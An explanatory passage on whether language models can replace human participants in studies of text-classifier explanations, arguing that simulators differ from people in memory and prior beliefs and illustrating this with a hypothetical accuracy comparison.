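The differences that matter for text classifiers are often small. In Hase and Bansal's forward test on text, every kind of explanation changed people's accuracy by less than four points. Simulators are least reliable for differences this small, which are also the ones that human studies need the most participants to detect. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) concludes that simulation cannot yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases also affect human decisions.

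### Imitating an intuition and imitating a learner

A language model can be good at reproducing what people already believe. In Qu and colleagues' study, for example, BART's estimates closely matched people's judgements of how positive a word seems. But that result concerns people's beliefs before they see an explanation. To stand in for participants, a language model would also have to reproduce how an explanation changes those beliefs.

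A language model standing in for human subjects has to do more than read explanations correctly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) judged simulators by how well they agreed with human annotators about what a model's explanation implied for a new question. The annotators were told to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Agreement under those rules would show that a language model can interpret an explanation as a careful reader does, but not that it forgets, loses interest or distrusts an odd reason as ordinary participants might.

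Those differences could change which explanation looks best. Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember 16 examples, while a simulator has every example in its prompt. A language model may also already associate "no problems" with satisfied customers. A contextual pattern showing this would then give the model no new information, even if it helped a person who thought of "problems" as a complaint.

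To test for this, researchers could give people and a simulator the same words and explanations and compare how much each improves. Suppose both start at 50% accuracy on unintuitive words. Contextual patterns raise people to 65%, but 50 full reviews raise them to only 55%, because few people read that many closely. The simulator processes all the text and reaches 95% with either explanation. Its results would not show the advantage of the shorter explanation, even though it matched people's intuitions perfectly at the start.
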